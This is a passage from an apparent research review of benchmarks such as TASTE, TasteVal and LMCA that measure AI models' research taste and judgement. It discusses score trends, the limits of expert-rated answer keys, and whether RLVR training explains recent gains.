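Part of the problem was that models gave too much weight to the question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions, which were to judge each proposal on its merits and not on how well it answered the question. But on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 was right only 31% of the time with the question shown and 47% with it hidden. Five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on these pairs when Baig and colleagues hid the question.

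The wording of the task may matter too. In the main test, each model predicted how a particular researcher had scored the proposals. When the models were asked for their own judgement instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. With so few pairs, changes of this size could easily be noise.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, easier to complete or more novel. The models usually preferred the proposal they judged more important, but these judgments correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models' judgments of novelty correlated more strongly with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), but the models gave novelty almost no weight in their choices.

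### Predicting what researchers do next

Other tests compare models' judgments with what researchers later did. *TastyBench* used 38 papers from early 2024 about reinforcement learning for language models. It ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months, then had models compare summaries of the papers in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly, and longer summaries barely helped. Gemini did better when given the full introduction and methods, reaching a correlation of 0.525, but those sections often contain hints of the results.

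No person took this test, so it can't show whether the models were worse than researchers. It also left out failed projects, since every paper had at least 20 citations. The poor scores may partly reflect a lack of training on this kind of task, because the judges that Tong and colleagues trained on citations do much better at a similar one.

In a 2026 test of experiment planning, seven models saw only the main result of each of four recent AI safety papers and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged which proposals matched the papers' other findings. Together, the models anticipated all eight of these findings in one paper but only two of seven in another. Results varied more between papers than between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as the more capable Fable 5 on all four papers.

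A proposal that doesn't match the paper may still be a good experiment. In the hardest paper, five of the seven hidden findings concerned a single training technique, which a sensible researcher might not have chosen to study. The models' low score on that paper could reflect its unusual focus as much as poor planning.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to whole fields. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from research available in 2025, which the study compared with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. By contrast, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The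 results don't necessarily conflict, because a well-designed study can look quite different from the one researchers chose to do.

### Judgement with experimental feedback

Models do much better when they can learn from experiments as they go. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight AI research problems. Each model designed its own experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent did the programming for all of them, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison.

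TasteVal measures taste by how much compute a model needs to match the best human expert's score on each problem. A model that needs half as much compute as the experts scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 43% as much compute as the experts. Each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

By this measure, the leading models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. When further experiments bring only small improvements, a slightly higher score can mean a large saving in computing, so the faster figure may exaggerate how quickly judgement is improving.

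TasteVal gives models a fixed problem and a score, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, where agents outperformed human researchers at reducing measurable alignment failures. *TASTE* tests how well models judge which problem is worth working on before anyone has run an experiment. Both abilities are called research taste, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

### Why one measure rises and the other doesn't

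The models in *TASTE* came out between October 2025 and July 2026, while the index goes back to late 2024. *TASTE* has a margin of error of about ten points, so it would probably miss a gradual improvement over nine months. Its flat results are therefore weaker evidence against progress than the index's rise is for it.

The index also contains more questions that a program can check. The decision theory questions have an answer key, and software can check whether two probabilities contradict each other. Together these tests make up 40% of the index, and they resemble the tasks that RLVR rewards. These tests can't explain the whole rise, though, because LMCA scores have been rising too.

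These explanations address the trend but not the low scores on *TASTE*. Judging a project takes more outside knowledge than judging an argument. Almost everything you need to find the mistake about Aunt Dahlia is on the page. To judge a plan for monitoring AI systems, you need to know what other people have tried and guess whether the method will work. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements between the researchers. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and ease differently, and in 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work.

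The way *TASTE* selected its proposals also made it hard for models. Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals and helped to discard the ones it judged weak. If leading models detect similar weaknesses, the remaining differences between proposals would mostly be ones they miss. LMCA also includes some hard cases, because the researchers deliberately added critiques on which the best AI judges disagreed. But it has many clearly good and clearly bad arguments from a variety of sources as well.

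Errors in the researchers' preferences explain less than you might expect. Suppose one proposal in each pair is really better, and two researchers independently identify it with the same probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement of 77% means that

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

which gives a q of about 0.87. A perfect judge would then match the preferred answers 87% of the time. A model that matches them 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time, so correcting for errors in the answers barely improves its result.

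The models had fewer resources than the researchers, who could talk to a colleague. Each model worked alone from the text, without looking anything up. A search for earlier work could have corrected some mistakes about novelty. More reasoning helped Fable 5, so more time and better tools might help further, but extra reasoning alone did little for most of the other models.

The need for outside knowledge and the way the proposals were selected look like the best explanations for the low scores. The short period and the small number of pairs could easily hide a slow improvement, though. To find out, researchers could have the same experts rate human-written arguments and proposals on the same topics, then test older and newer models on both.

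### When expert opinion is the answer key

Neither test can show that a model has better judgement than the people who rated the material. In the calculation above, a perfect judge scores 87% on *TASTE*, but a model that copied the researchers' mistakes could score 100%. A future model that scored 95% would be very good at predicting these researchers' judgements, including the wrong ones.

The index has the same limit. Emery Cooper, one of its creators, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a high score on LMCA mostly means agreeing with one careful reader. Other researchers rated some of the arguments independently. For about 50, four to six people gave ratings and then spent seven or eight hours in total discussing them. These raters agreed with each other more than people agreed with models. In the earlier version, raters sometimes gave very different reasons for similar verdicts.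 Four people rated the strength of one critique of a voting system from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35.

If today's experts share a false assumption about AI, a model that questioned it would lose marks on LMCA, and checking the ratings with more experts from the same community wouldn't reveal the error. Cooper also reviewed her largest disagreements with the strongest AI judges. This can catch arguments that a tired reader misunderstood, but it could also pull the ratings towards the models' existing judgments.

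The consistency checks avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. But a model can be consistent and wrong. For example, a model that treated it as certain that the Earth is flat and reasoned carefully from there could pass every check.

A better way to judge research proposals is to carry them out. A funder could pick some pairs from *TASTE*, pay teams to complete both projects without telling them which one the researchers had preferred, and compare the findings. This would test the researchers' judgement as well as the models', but it would be slow and expensive, and people would still have to judge which findings mattered. Most philosophical arguments can't be checked this way.

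### Did RLVR cause the rise?

The index rose while developers were expanding RLVR, but they also improved pretraining and trained models on human and AI feedback during those years. Cooper and colleagues found that scores on the earlier version of LMCA followed models' general capabilities, which many kinds of training improve. They also found that letting a model reason before rating an argument didn't usually help, which counts against the idea that improvements in written reasoning produced the gains. However, the models they tested date from 2025, and RLVR may improve a model's judgement even when it answers without reasoning first.

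Anthropic helped build the index and makes the model that leads it, so it could have used tests like these to choose between training methods. Those choices could also have raised scores without any additional RLVR.

Researchers could separate these causes by requesting access to LMCA from Redwood and running it on the Olmo 3 checkpoints. If the score jumped at the RLVR stage, after the model had already learned to follow instructions, that would be direct evidence that practice on checkable tasks improves how well models judge arguments. If the score rose mainly during pretraining or imitation, RLVR would account for less of the improvement.
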